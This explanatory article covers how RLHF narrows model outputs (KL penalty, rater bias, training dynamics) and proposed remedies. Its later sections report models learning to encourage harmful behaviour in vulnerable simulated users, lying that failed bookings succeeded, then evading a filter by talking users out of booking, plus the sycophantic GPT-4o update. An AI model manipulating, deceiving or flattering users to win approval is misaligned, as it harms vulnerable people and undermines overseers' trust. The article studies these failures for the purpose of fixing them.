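Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. One is the KL penalty's starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a perfect reward model and ask whether the policy's answers match the split in people's preferences. Suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, but the starting model gives A only 10 per cent of the time. With Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy gives A with probability

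(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Although 80 per cent of people prefer A, the policy usually gives B. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the policy would match the 80 to 20 split, but only for β = 1. A smaller β exaggerates small majorities. With the same even start and 51 per cent preferring A, the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time for β = 0.1 and 98 per cent for β = 0.01. With no penalty, it always gives A. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the complete loss of one side's view.

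When researchers sampled pairs of answers from real starting models, one answer was often far more probable than the other. They suggest this may be because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to shrink rapidly with length.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln p for each answer, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to eʳ. Used alone, the bonus encourages meaningless text, so they apply it only to answers to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability. The mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences fell by 29 per cent for one language model and 41 per cent for another, but in one setting the average answer became almost twice as long. Matching the split among raters is also a questionable goal for factual questions, where the minority may be wrong.

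A second possible cause lies in the ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that people prefer familiar, predictable text, so a reward model learns to favour answers that the starting model already considers likely:

reward = true quality + α ln p₀

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from *HelpSteer* in which both answers had the same correctness rating and tested whether raters considered the more predictable answer more helpful. They measured predictability with two language models and got estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

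With this reward, the formula for the optimal policy raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If three equally good answers start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the power is 3 and the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The measured values of α cannot be used directly here, because they come from a helpfulness scale and use the average log-probability per token. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the preference for predictable text may be justified.

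Collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that for some models and datasets, the model's answers are more varied than the human examples it is meant to match.

A third explanation concerns the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer either "1" or "2", with equal reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually "1", which the starting model favoured. According to the formula, training should have preserved the starting model's ratio of "1"s to "2"s. The runs therefore lost more variety than the optimum requires, unless the starting model almost never answered "2".

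The way training reaches the optimum can explain this. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter, an update without a KL penalty changes that parameter in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy answers "1" 60 per cent of the time and "2" 30 per cent, and fails the remaining 10 per cent. The average reward is 0.9, so the parameter for "1" rises by 0.06 and the one for "2" by only 0.03. The gap between them widens even though both answers earn the same reward. Once every sampled answer passes, only the KL penalty can restore the balance, and a weak penalty does so slowly.

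*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly holds that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues instead that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. These claims can both be true, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible even though no user will ever see it.

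Two of these papers propose changing the reward to preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides an outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. An outcome that appears twice as often receives half as much reward each time, and the policy ends up producing each outcome in proportion to its original reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give all answers above a quality threshold the same basic reward and add a bonus for answers the starting model rarely gives. This bonus exactly cancels the starting model's preferences. In the example with excellent, good and poor answers, if each kind were a single answer and the threshold were 0.8, the optimum would be 48 per cent excellent, 48 per cent good and 4 per cent poor.

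With this second method, many runs of the "1" or "2" task learned to give both numbers about equally often. On creative prompts, one version produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 under RLOO, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. By another measure, based on meaning, its answers were no more varied than GRPO's and less varied than the starting model's.

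The trained model can still produce some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before preference training. A different prompt could not have brought back so many unusual answers if training had erased them.

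Less variety may be what a developer wants when a question has one correct answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which 40 to 79 per cent of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, each produced answers that all meant the same thing after preference training. The same paper describes repetition that has little to do with reward. Another research group traced one model's repeated stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

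### Approval from a few vulnerable users

Reward for a behaviour can also come from a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Some would approve if it encouraged the harmful behaviour, while others preferred honest advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

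A policy can learn to give harmful answers to a small group of users because it can respond differently to different prompts. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and that they approve of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time and honest advice 30 per cent of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and honest advice 80 per cent of the time. Honest advice for everyone earns 79 per cent approval overall. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises this to 80.2 per cent, a gain that a developer could easily overlook. But in conversations with vulnerable users, the gain is 60 percentage points. For β = 0.2, the optimal policy there multiplies the odds of encouragement over honest advice by e³, or about 20. This factor does not depend on the share of users who are vulnerable. If they are rare, training includes fewer of their conversations, but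 the reward difference in each is just as large.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book travel but encountered an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

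The experiments show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it. Language models simulated all the users, whose descriptions included traits such as being gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on telling the model that users were gullible, but a real chatbot may have weaker clues about its users.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Raters who write their own prompts and chat with the model are an exception, because they may reveal something about themselves.

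### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

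The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A small change in the weight of one reward can have a large effect when two answers have similar total rewards. Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.6 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.8. The honest answer leads by 0.05 if thumbs ratings make up half of the total, but the flattering answer leads by the same amount if they make up 70 per cent. With β at 0.02 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, this change moves the policy from 92 per cent honest answers to 92 per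 cent flattering ones.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company put more weight on the positive results from users. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such ratings even if it has become less useful.

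The episode is better evidence that the combination of changes failed than that thumbs ratings alone caused the failure. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs reward differed. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release.

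### A concentrated reward or the wrong one?

A reward can be concentrated on a few answers, or it can favour the wrong answers, and these faults need different remedies. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of answers are excellent and 80 per cent are poor. Here we also assume that a quarter of the poor answers flatter the user. The table shows the optimal policy for three scores that raters might give to flattery. The strict cutoff gives 1 to whichever kind of answer raters score highest, and 0 to everything else.

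| Raters' score for flattery | Graded reward: excellent | Graded reward: flattering | Strict cutoff: excellent | Strict cutoff: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 1% | 75% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 57% | 75% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 79% | Almost 0% | 97% |

When raters aren't fooled by flattery, the strict cutoff changes only the mix of excellent, good and poor answers. When they score flattery slightly below excellent answers, the graded reward teaches the policy to flatter, while the strict cutoff largely prevents this. When they score flattery highest, both rewards teach it, and the cutoff does so more completely. Concentrating the reward therefore amplifies whatever raters score highest.

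A finer scale would not help if it measures the wrong thing. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments approved of the harmful encouragement, so a ten-point satisfaction score would probably have rewarded it too.

Correcting the target requires different evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to features more common in the answers raters chose than in those they rejected. Its remedy is to add comparisons in which an answer with the unwanted feature loses. For the failed bookings, a developer could check the booking system's record, which would expose a lie that the user could not see.
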